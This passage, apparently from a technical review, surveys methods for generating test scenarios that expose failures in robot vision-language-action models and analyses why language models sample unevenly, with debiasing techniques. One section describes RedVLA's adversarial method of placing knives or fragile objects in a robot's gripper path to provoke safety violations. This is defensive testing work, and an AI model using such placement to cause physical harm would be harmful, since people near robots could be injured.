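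MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of this grid with 10,000 scenarios. Uniform random sampling filled 48.4%, and CMA-ES, an optimiser that searched only for slow runs, filled 38.9%. CMA-ES draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the settings that scored best, so it tends to settle in one area.

Random sampling did worse than MAP-Elites because the features combine several settings, so sampling every setting evenly doesn't sample the features evenly. A nearly perfect steering path, for example, requires all five errors to be close to zero at once. The combined error falls below one centimetre in only about one in 19,000 random scenarios, so a set of 10,000 will more often than not contain none.

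The search found a surprising failure among these nearly perfect paths. When one bottle stood close behind the other, the arm stopped at the front one, even though the simulated person was steering towards the back one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The arm's planning software assigned a much lower cost to a bottle once the arm was near it, so as the arm passed the front bottle, the software overestimated the chance that this was the goal. The simulated person also pushed the joystick more gently when the next point on the path was close, and the arm's own movement cancelled out the push.

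Changing the cost rule removed the failure, and so did having the simulated person push the joystick as hard as possible. The failure therefore depended partly on how the researchers modelled the person. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failure was not purely an artefact of simulation.

The grid had no feature for whether the bottles were lined up. Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed the alignment only when they replayed failures from a part of the grid where they had expected none. They suggest that testers look at the first failures, add new features based on them, and search again.

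### Predicting a run instead of simulating it

MAP-Elites needs thousands of runs. At two minutes each, 10,000 runs take one processor about two weeks. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out, to reduce the number of runs needed.

Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, a quality diversity algorithm searches for scenarios using the network's predictions, without running any simulations. The outer loop repairs a selection of the resulting scenarios, simulates them, and trains the network on the outcomes. At first the network is often wrong, and the search tends to choose scenarios that the network wrongly predicts to be difficult. Simulating those scenarios produces the data needed to correct the network's errors.

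Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on the joystick task and on a task in which a person and a robot arm work on the same three objects. With 10,000 simulated scenarios each, the surrogate method reached a significantly higher QD score than MAP-Elites in two of three settings, with no significant difference in the third. It saved computing time only in the shared task, where a run took a couple of minutes. In the joystick task, where a run took seconds, training and running the network took longer than the simulations it saved.

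The surrogate method also found failures when the bottles were far apart and the steering was nearly perfect, a part of the joystick grid where MAP-Elites had found none. A tester using only MAP-Elites might have concluded that the arm was reliable there.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the robot had two objects left to work on and moved towards the nearer one because it predicted that the person would probably go elsewhere. The person chose the same object, and the robot had to go all the way back to the other. This confirms that the failure can happen with real hardware, but it doesn't show how often people would move that way. Some of the other failures turned out to be caused by bugs in the simulator, such as the simulated arm being unable to reach some places that the real arm could.

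### Searching a robot model's activations

In the grids described so far, people chose the features. Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, instead uses the tested VLA to determine which scenes count as different. It searches for scenes in LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Of the 25 numbers that describe a scene, ten give the positions of objects, six give the position and angle of the camera, and nine give the lamp's position and the colours of the table background and reflections.

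In each round, CMA-ES proposes eight scenes, and a separate solver repairs any in which the objects no longer match the instruction. The VLA then attempts each scene four times. The score is the share of attempts that fail, except that a scene scores zero if all four fail.

At the start of each run, the program reads the activations in the VLA's last layer before its action output, which are between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. It averages them over the four runs and reduces them to two numbers by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. These two numbers preserve about half of the variation and determine the scene's cell in a 100-by-100 grid.

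Because there are only four possible scores (0, 25, 50 and 75%), a new scene often ties with the best one in its cell, which gives CMA-ES little information to guide its search. Q-DEG therefore compares each scene's score with a threshold for its cell, which starts at zero and rises slowly. If the robot fails three times out of four in the first scene in a cell, that scene beats the threshold by 0.75, and the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards its score, to 0.075. A second scene with the same score in that cell beats the threshold by only 0.675. As the reward for staying in the same cell gradually shrinks, CMA-ES moves towards cells where it has found few difficult scenes.

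The program also subtracts a penalty for the size of each repair, so that the search doesn't drift towards scenes that break the task. When a batch brings no improvement, the search restarts from the hardest scene in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods on three VLAs. One drew scenes at random close to the benchmark's default settings, and the other used CMA-ES to maximize failures without rewarding variety. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, so Q-DEG could fill at most 8% of its 10,000 cells. A scene counted as usable if the VLA both failed and succeeded in it at least once.

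All three methods found hundreds of usable scenes, although random sampling caused few failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Pure failure maximization found as many usable scenes as Q-DEG on two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. On π0.5, where usable scenes were hardest to find, Q-DEG found the most. A separate image model compared pictures of the scenes, and by this measure Q-DEG's were the most varied on all three models. This measure of variety is fairer than the activation grid, which only Q-DEG was designed to fill.

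### What the zero rule leaves out

An appendix reports a fourth method, which drew all the settings uniformly from their full ranges. With the same budget, it found on average 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Few of its scenes counted as usable because the models failed too consistently in them.

The rule that excludes such scenes affects the search more than it might seem. Let *f* be the VLA's true failure rate in a scene. All four rollouts fail with probability *f*⁴, and the rule then replaces a score of one with zero, so the average score is

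$$f - f^4$$

| True failure rate | Chance that all four succeed | Chance that all four fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | under 0.01% | 5% |
| 25% | 32% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 44% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 32% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 66% | 24% |

The average score is highest for scenes in which the VLA fails about 63% of the time. A scene with a failure rate of 90% scores no better than one with a failure rate of 25%.

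This suits Zhao and colleagues, who wanted successful runs from difficult scenes to train the VLA on, but it suits a tester less well. Suppose a robot can't open doors and fails every time the cupboard is closed. All of those scenes would score zero, and the search would move away from them. Regret would also exclude impossible scenes, but it would keep the closed-cupboard scenes as long as some other robot could open the cupboard.

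### Training on the scenes that the search found

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each VLA on its own successes. They took the shortest successful run from every usable scene, added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting, and held back a fifth of the scenes for evaluation. The table gives success rates in per cent for the original model and for the models trained on each method's scenes:

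| Model and evaluation scenes | Original | Random | Failure only | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST: default tasks | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| π0-FAST: random scenes | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| π0-FAST: failure-only scenes | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| π0-FAST: Q-DEG scenes | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: default tasks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: random scenes | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
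| OpenVLA-OFT: failure-only scenes | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: Q-DEG scenes | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π0.5: default tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| π0.5: random scenes | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| π0.5: failure-only scenes | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| π0.5: Q-DEG scenes | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Training on Q-DEG's scenes improved the original model on all nine sets of difficult scenes and gave the best result on six of them. The largest gain, from 38.0% to 81.8%, was on the kind of scene Q-DEG generates. For π0-FAST, two of the three gains were only about one or two percentage points. Every method also made the models somewhat worse at the default tasks.

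The appendix weakens the case for search a little. When π0.5 trained on the roughly 179 scenes from uniform sampling, its success rate on Q-DEG's scenes rose to 71.7%, slightly above the result for pure failure maximization. It reached 60.2% on the failure-only scenes, slightly above Q-DEG's 58.0%. Simple sampling over a wide range may therefore provide much of the benefit for a strong model, but it produced almost nothing for the weaker models to train on.

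The last experiment gave a real arm two tasks, grabbing a bowl from the centre of the table and grabbing the bowl next to a plate. The researchers built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They gave every method 832 simulated rollouts to find scenes for further training. The original model received the same amount of extra training on the old demonstrations. In the real trials, a run succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes.

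The original model often reached for an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, and the one trained by pure failure maximization often reached for a spot to its lower right. The model trained with Q-DEG moved to the bowl more consistently, and Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed the others. But each model had only 20 trials per task, so even 15 successes against 10 would be weak evidence, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The trials also tested the retrained models rather than the scenes, so they don't show whether the failures found in simulation happen on the real table.

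### Learning where failures are likely

Kanwal and colleagues trained a separate model to predict failures. Their FATE-VLA experiments tested four VLAs on a single task, picking up one of seven objects, including a can, a carrot and a sponge. They chose this task because it was simple and VLAs had done best on it in earlier studies, so failures should have been harder to find. Each scene specified the object, its position and its orientation.

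The search begins as adaptive random testing. Once it has produced both a success and a failure, the program trains the predictor, then retrains it after every run. The predictor is either a decision tree, which splits the scenes by a series of yes-or-no questions, or a random forest, which averages 150 such trees.

The simpler variants sort the candidates by distance and run the first one predicted to fail. Another variant gives every candidate a weighted score:

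$$\text{score} = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of failure and *d* is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, rescaled to lie between zero and one. The weight α grows with the share of the budget already used, up to 0.85. Suppose candidate A has *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, and candidate B has *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.8. At scene 20 of 200, α is 0.1 and the program ranks B higher, by 0.76 to 0.27. At scene 170, α is 0.85 and it ranks A higher, by about 0.80 to 0.46.

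These are the median shares of runs that failed, in per cent:

| VLA | Random scenes | Distance only | Best variant with a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

The predictor accounts for nearly all of the gain on EO-1 and π0, as it does on GR00T-N1.6. Even the weakest variant with a predictor reached 62.8% on GR00T-N1.6, so choosing the best variant afterwards matters little. OpenVLA-7b failed almost everywhere, so a search can't add much.

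On GR00T-N1.6, the variant that sorted candidates with a random forest caused the most failures, but it found them with only 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random scenes. The weighted score caused slightly fewer failures (62.8%) but found them with 97.1% of the objects. A search that has learned that one object is difficult can keep selecting it and so find a narrower range of failures.

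The choice of scenes alone could lower GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. Suppose, for example, that the robot succeeds in 85% of runs in the easy part of the scenario space and 25% in the hard part. Its overall success rate would be 65% if a third of the scenes were hard, and 35% if five sixths were.

Neither figure estimates how often the robot would succeed in use. The lower one would probably change with a larger budget, and the higher one was measured with seven randomly chosen objects at random positions on a simulated desk. A kitchen or workshop is unlikely to have that mixture of objects.

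### Unsafe runs that complete the task

In both of these studies, a run counts as a failure only if the robot doesn't complete its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores safety violations separately. Its method adds one dangerous or fragile object to an ordinary scene and leaves the instruction unchanged. It first records the robot's normal movements to find where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth, then places the object in one of those areas. If the robot avoids the object, the method moves it about a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

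On π0.5, the attack caused a violation in 95.5% of trials on average, while the robot completed its task in 62.1%. These percentages add up to 157.6%, so at least 57.6% of trials had both a violation and a completed task. An oracle that checked only task completion would have passed all of those trials.

More capable models tended to have more violations. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks and had a violation rate of 90.5% under attack, while the older OpenVLA completed 76.5% and had a violation rate of 64.9%. Some violations can occur only after an earlier step, such as picking up the wrong object, so a robot that never completes that step can't commit them. A low violation rate may therefore reflect either safe behavior or low ability.

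The 95.5% figure counts a violation in any of up to ten attempts. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the scenes they had optimised against π0.5 on the same model, a single run caused a violation 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% before optimisation. Much of the difference between 57.0% and 95.5% therefore probably comes from repeated attempts rather than better placement. Placement mattered more for OpenVLA-OFT, where the single-run rate rose from 46.9% to 70.5%.

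The researchers also set up three tasks that real robot arms had completed in over 90% of ordinary trials. When they laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials. This is good evidence that the robots don't avoid such objects, though people placed the objects deliberately.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, used systematic enumeration instead of search. They turned published reports of unsafe robot behaviour into eight kinds of fault that they could inject into a simulation. For example, they hid an object from the camera, swapped the roles of two objects in the instruction, lowered friction, delayed one arm's commands, or made one hand let go before the other was ready.

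The experiments covered six tasks and two robot models, or 12 task-model pairs. Five faults applied to all 12 pairs, giving 60 combinations. Two faults changed the instruction, so they applied only to the model that takes instructions and added 12 combinations. The handover fault applied to only one task and added two, for a total of 74.

EAST sets its whole list of tests before the first run, so earlier results can't change later tests. After each run, it checks whether the fault took effect and whether the robot encountered the intended danger. It judges safety only after these checks, and separately from whether the robot completed the task. For instance, if a robot stops before a handover begins, the run doesn't count as a safety failure or as evidence that the robot handled the danger well.

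In each of five repetitions, EAST included all 74 combinations and obtained valid evidence for 63. It exposed the robots to the intended dangers about as often as random choice among valid faults did. Its advantage was therefore in what it covered and recorded, and there is little sign that its individual tests were harder. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. In one, the handover succeeded even though one hand released the object before the receiving hand was ready.

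### Comparing the results

Most of these comparisons gave each method the same number of runs, which is the right starting point, but the same number of runs can take different amounts of computation, as it did with the surrogate network on the joystick task. The distribution used for random sampling matters at least as much, and a claim that search beats random sampling is hard to interpret without it. Zhao and colleagues sampled near the default settings in their main comparison and uniformly in the appendix. With π0-FAST, one of these methods found hundreds of usable scenes and the other found none.

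The choice of diversity measure can also decide in advance which method scores best. Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured success by the number of filled cells in a grid that only MAP-Elites was designed to fill. Tian and colleagues counted combinations of task, robot model and fault, and EAST was designed to include all 74. Drawing 74 tests at random, with repeats allowed, would include only about 47 combinations on average. Such results are useful to testers who care about the grid's features or these combinations, but they aren't independent evidence that a method finds more kinds of fault.

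Using activations means that people don't have to choose the features, but the search can then overlook differences that the model doesn't represent. Suppose a VLA has never learned to detect cupboard doors. Its activations may be almost the same for an open and a closed cupboard, so both scenes would go in the same cell. The search would get no reward for trying both, even though this is the difference that the robot gets wrong. In any case, the door could vary only if the researchers had included it among the 25 settings.

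The number of rollouts per scene affects all of these results. Kanwal and colleagues ran each scene once and repeated the whole search ten times. Repeating the search gives a reliable average for it, but a scene in which the robot usually succeeds can still count as a failure. Four rollouts per scene help less than one might expect, because a scene with a true failure rate of 5% has a 19% chance of at least one failure in four runs. At that rate, 800 such scenes would yield about 148 "usable" ones.

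Keeping the hardest scene in each cell makes this worse because it favors scenes where the robot failed more often by chance. If ten scenes with a true failure rate of 25% land in the same cell, there is a 38% chance that at least one fails in exactly three of its four runs, which gives it the highest score the zero rule allows. The fine-tuning table probably shows the same effect. Every random scene held back for π0.5 had failed at least once in its first four runs, so the measured success rate in those runs was at most 75%. The original model succeeded 77.4% of the time when it attempted these scenes again.

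Testers can correct for this by rerunning the selected scenes and estimating failure rates from the new runs alone. Tian and colleagues did something similar for a few behaviours, with eight exact replays and 80 replays that changed the robot model's random seed. For a search the size of Q-DEG's, rerunning the 40 hardest scenes 20 times each would add 800 rollouts to the original 3,200. The typical error in each scene's failure rate would be at most about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 25 with four rollouts.

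## Measurements of how language models sample

In the searches on simulated robots, random number generators supplied the random settings, so the researchers knew how often each setting should appear. A language model that writes scenes picks the settings itself, with probabilities that nobody has written down. Researchers can measure these probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting the answers. The results are easiest to judge when the request states the correct probabilities.

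### Draws from a stated distribution

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, ran this test on Gemini and Qwen3 models. In each of 1,024 separate calls, they asked for one value drawn with equal probability from a set, such as the digits 0 to 9. An even generator would return each digit about 102 times. All four models in their main comparison returned some digits far too often, and neither a larger model (Qwen3-32B) nor a newer one (Gemini 3.0 Pro) came close to passing a test for even draws. Qwen3-32B was the least uneven of the four, but its result was still roughly as uneven as picking evenly among five of the digits and never returning the other five.

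In another experiment, the model played a guard choosing which of four servers to inspect, and the prompt said that each server should have the same chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they chose only about once in 1,000 calls. If a model chose among four states of a cupboard door with the same bias, and the robot always failed in the rarely chosen state, a tester would need about 3,000 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, instead of the 11 needed if all four states were equally likely.

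The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. When Gu and colleagues listed five moves as "left, right, up, down, fire", the model chose "up" most often. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right". The third option did well in both lists, and when Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they tended to make C, also the third option, the correct answer. A tester can remove the bias from position by having a program shuffle the options before each call, so that each option is equally likely to appear in any position. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for particular values, such as the numbers 7 and 42, which the models also chose too often.

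In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured these deviations by asking models for a random number between 0 and 1. They compared the share of draws below each point with the share expected from a uniform distribution, and reported the largest gap. With 200 draws, a perfect generator has a gap of about 0.06 on average. The gap was 0.268 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.717 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 probably gave nearly the same number in every call, because a model that always answered 0.717 would have the same gap and a Wasserstein distance of 0.297, close to the 0.300 measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

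In one of their tasks, which is a little closer to writing scenes, Qwen3.5-9B had to describe a person in a coat for an image generator, with stated target distributions for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. One coat in seven should have been white, but fewer than one in 100 was. A tester who checked only the average height would have found it about right, but the standard deviation was 6.2 centimetres instead of 10. If the heights followed a bell curve, people taller than 189 centimetres appeared about 1/26 as often as they should have.

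### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

These failures occur even when the model understands the request. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips generated by a Python program and asked whether each set fitted a stated probability of heads. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities. They then had it generate flips for the same probabilities and judged those sets in the same way. The sets often failed to match the requested probability, except for the two coins that always land on one side.

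Xiao and colleagues tested every probability of a one from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 draws for each. The share of ones differed from the requested probability by about 20 percentage points on average, while truly random draws would be off by about three. The average error was 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a one, and 12 points with one wording that gave both probabilities, but the best wording varied from model to model. Longer reasoning before answering helped Llama 3.1 slightly and gave no consistent improvement for GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5.

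To find out how often a model writes closed cupboards into its scenes, a tester has to generate scenes and count the closed cupboards. Asking the model isn't enough, because its answer may be a sensible estimate for real kitchens and still be far from the rate in the scenes it writes.

### Repetition in open-ended writing

Most requests for a scene, like requests for a story, don't state any probabilities. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories in response to five versions of "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of just 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

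Testers can use models from different companies to get more variety, but overlap between the models limits how much they gain. Hamilton and Mimno found that nearly all the common words appeared in the output of all four models, although the favourite names differed. This somewhat overstates the similarity, because they kept only words that at least half of the models used. Still, pooling the four models would not have removed the lighthouses. If several models underrepresent the same kind of kitchen, combining them gives a tester more scenes but does not fill that gap.

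Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, studied repetition across separate calls. They asked GPT-5-mini for five ideas in each of 200 calls and counted how many ideas from the last 50 calls were near-copies of ideas from the first 50. They identified near-copies by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The share of near-copies was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions.

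Later calls produce more repeats only because there are more earlier ideas to repeat. The model doesn't change between calls, so the last call draws from the same distribution as the first, although Lingo and Chhajer call the pattern a progressive loss of diversity. A generator that chose evenly among 600 exam questions would also reach 34%. By the same calculation, the packaging ideas behave like an even choice among about 6,000, so a model's variety on one subject is weak evidence of its variety on another.

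### When a skewed draw would hide a failure

A skew in a language model's output hides a robot failure only if it affects something that changes the robot's behaviour and makes the conditions that cause the failure rarer. A preference for stories about lighthouse keepers therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model will miss failures, and naming the person in the kitchen Elias doesn't change what the robot does. A generator that closed the cupboard in 90% of its scenes would be badly skewed, but it would expose a robot that can't open doors sooner than a generator that closed it half the time would.

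The requests differ too. "Write a story" leaves the content to the model, whereas a prompt for a kitchen scene usually lists the task, the available objects and the simulator's rules. Those details could narrow the model's choices further or push it away from its usual answers. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their figures come from simple prompts. These studies are a good reason to measure the scenes a model writes, but they can't be used to predict which scenes will be missing.

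### Proposed causes

One explanation is likelihood training, the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If people who write about random numbers mention 7 more often than 4, a model that predicts text well will do the same. Gu and colleagues suggest this is why models favor 42. It can't be the whole explanation, because an option's position in a list also affects how often models choose it.

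The models' stories also don't reproduce the word frequencies of the text the models had seen. Hamilton and Mimno found that "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of recent novels and 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. They also searched OLMo 3's public training data, where the name was almost as rare in web fiction as in novels. Even in the stories used in the later stages of training, it occurred only 52.7 times per million words, and just 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words.

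Another explanation blames preference tuning, in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. A common form maximises a reward *r*(*y*) for each answer *y*, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π₀. The best solution has the form

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that raters slightly favour familiar-sounding answers, so that the reward includes a term α log π₀(*y*). If answers are otherwise equally good, this gives

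$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With α = β, tuning squares every probability and rescales the results, which is the same as halving the temperature. In the invented cupboard example, this raised "open" from 90% to about 99%. A mild preference for typical answers could therefore nearly eliminate rare ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the later stages of training, collectively called post-training, are responsible. Gu and colleagues asked models for a digit without letting them reason first, and measured the probability of each possible answer. Qwen3-8B gave 97% of the probability to two digits and less than 0.01% each to four others. Before post-training, the same model gave every digit between 5.0% and 13.5%. OLMo 3 showed a similar contrast. But post-training includes training on example answers and reasoning tasks as well as preference tuning, and this comparison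 doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't test whether raters favour typical answers.

The stories are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories OLMo 3 was trained on in the stage that uses example answers, 8.0% of those in a preference-tuning stage and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and towards the few stories that seem safe, but they leave this for future work. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories and counting the lighthouses in the stories it then generates would test part of this.

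The lack of memory between calls explains repeats but not unevenness, since a fair die has no memory either. Memory can, however, let a model correct its own skew. When Gu and colleagues included all earlier draws in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew digits fairly evenly, though it tended to avoid values close to the last one. When the prompt included only the last draw, the sequence jumped back and forth between 7 and the digits 1 and 2. Asking for all 1,024 values in a single call gave a fairly even mix in some cases, but one sequence repeated itself every ten values, and the first value in each batch was still biased.

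### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Gu and colleagues tried raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the next token more even, first up to 2 and then up to 10. The draws moved somewhat closer to the target but never passed the test, and at the highest settings the models often failed to put their answer in the required format.

Raising the temperature moderately does too little to even out Qwen3-8B's digit probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the two most likely digits would together still have at least 82% of the probability, and each of the four least likely would have at most 0.6%. An extreme temperature would even them out, but the program applies the temperature to every token, including those that have to be right.

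Suppose that only one token is correct at some point in a scene file, and that the model assigns it a probability of 99.9% and splits the other 0.1% equally among 10,000 wrong tokens. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the correct token falls to 24%. A file with hundreds of such points would almost never be usable.

Programs usually prevent this by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one. The top-p setting, for instance, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. This also discards valid but rare options. In the example above, the top-p value of 0.95 that Gu and colleagues used for Qwen3 would keep only the two most likely digits, so the other eight could never appear. If the model reasons before it answers, changing the temperature only for the answer may also fail to change the value, because the value may already have been fixed during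 the reasoning.

Raising the temperature makes answers to open-ended requests somewhat more varied. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 for eight answers to each question in NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average number of distinct answers from 4.70 to 5.57. Not every service offers the temperature setting. For example, Lingo and Chhajer couldn't change it for GPT-5-mini.

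### Counting only valid outputs

Post-training looks better for diversity when only usable outputs count. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified only the form of the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two valid programs counted as different if they produced different outputs. This measure ignores superficial differences, such as renamed variables.

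Preference-tuned models had more diversity by this measure than models trained only on example answers, and both had more than the original base models, because more of their programs were valid. Suppose a base model writes six valid programs out of 32, all different, while a tuned model writes 28 valid ones, of which 14 are different. The tuned model repeats itself much more but still produces more than twice as many distinct valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues compared valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models did have more duplicates.

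The programming result is harder to interpret because the pairwise score also counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model could raise its diversity score by writing a mixture of working and broken programs. The creative writing score avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both, and preference-tuned models scored higher on it too. However, a language model judged the stories, and most of the models tested were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now old.

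Larger models generally had more valid diversity. Shypula and colleagues also report that small models, down to about 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were the most efficient per parameter. That is almost inevitable, because a model with 70 billion parameters would have to produce 140 times as many distinct programs as one with 500 million to be equally efficient by this measure.

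Which measure matters to a tester depends on how much effort it takes to reject invalid scenes. If a person has to inspect each scene, a tuned model that writes mostly valid scenes is probably the better choice. If a program can reject invalid scenes with almost no effort, the tester can discard most of the model's output, and repetition among the valid scenes becomes the main limit. Neither measure shows whether a particular rare condition, such as a closed cupboard in the dark, has appeared.

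### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues adapted a standard statistical method called rejection sampling to prompts. Suppose the tester wants closed cupboards in 30% of scenes. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin to propose "open" or "closed".
2. The prompt tells the model the proposal, that it came from a fair coin, and that the target is 30% closed.
3. The model decides whether to accept the proposal. It should always accept "open" and should accept "closed" with probability 3/7, or about 43%.
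4. If it rejects the proposal, the program flips again.

Half of the proposals are "open", and all of those pass. Another 3/14 of the proposals are "closed" and pass, so closed cupboards make up 3/14 ÷ (3/14 + 1/2) = 30% of the accepted scenes.

This helps even though the model still has to make a random decision in step 3, because its error now has less effect. If the model accepts "closed" with a probability ten percentage points too high, closed cupboards make up 34.6% of the scenes. The same error in a direct draw would give 40%.

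The average error for Llama 3.1 fell from about 20 points to 6, and the error for the other three models fell by more than half in most cases. When Xiao and colleagues kept the new wording but removed the coin flip, the error was about 12 points, so the wording accounts for some of the improvement. The model usually calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, but having it use the correct formula made the results slightly worse, and nobody has fully explained why.

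### Random strings as seeds

Misaki and Akiba's method, String Seed of Thought, prompts the model to write a random string and then use it to choose, so it needs no outside source of randomness. Models often do this by adding the characters' standard numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. With three door states, the string "K7m" gives 75 + 55 + 109 = 239, which leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. That remainder might stand for "closed".

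The characters a model generates aren't evenly distributed, but adding many of them together reduces the bias. If each character were independent and moderately biased, adding ten could make the three possible remainders almost equally likely. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose evenly among three options, the method cut the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the draws are from the target, from 0.106 to 0.005. This is close to the 0.003 that a real random number generator scored with the same number of draws. The method also raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench to 6.19 out of eight, more than raising the temperature did.

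The string method works less well if the model keeps writing similar strings. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and that some models use only the first character of the string.

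In Guo and colleagues' dual-seed comparison, the model writes two 16-character strings, shuffles each one and compares them position by position. It writes a 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. In a four-character example, the shuffled strings "K7m#" and "xQ2P" give 0010, which is binary for 2. Dividing 2 by 16, the number of possible four-digit results, gives 0.125. The model then converts this number into a door state, a height or anything else with a known distribution.

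The comparison cancels out a preference for particular characters as long as both strings share it. If the model produces K more often than other letters in both strings, neither string gains an advantage. Only ties shift the share of 1s away from 50%. If the two characters match 10% of the time, a 1 appears in 45% of positions.

In a test on five models and five distributions, this method had a smaller maximum gap than both direct requests and single strings in 24 of 25 cases. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B on practical tasks, where Guo and colleagues left out the shuffling:

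| | Direct request | One string | Two strings | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is A | 3.3% | 14.9% | 26.2% | 25% |
| Correct answer is C | 63.9% | 37.6% | 24.7% | 25% |
| Person is a woman | 77.8% | 83.6% | 47.7% | 50.5% |
| Coat is white | 0.9% | 5.4% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| Coat is brown | 13.3% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| Standard deviation of height | 6.2 cm | 4.9 cm | 11.9 cm | 10 cm |

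Two strings did best overall but made brown coats rarer than a direct request did. A tester who adopts such a correction should therefore count the results again. Both methods also make the model write much more text per draw.

### Stated probabilities and a memory of earlier outputs

The methods above need a list of options or a known distribution. Verbalized sampling, which can be used for open-ended ideas, has the model generate a probability for each of its candidates. Lingo and Chhajer use a version that discards an idea if the model estimates at least a 10% chance that another model would produce it.

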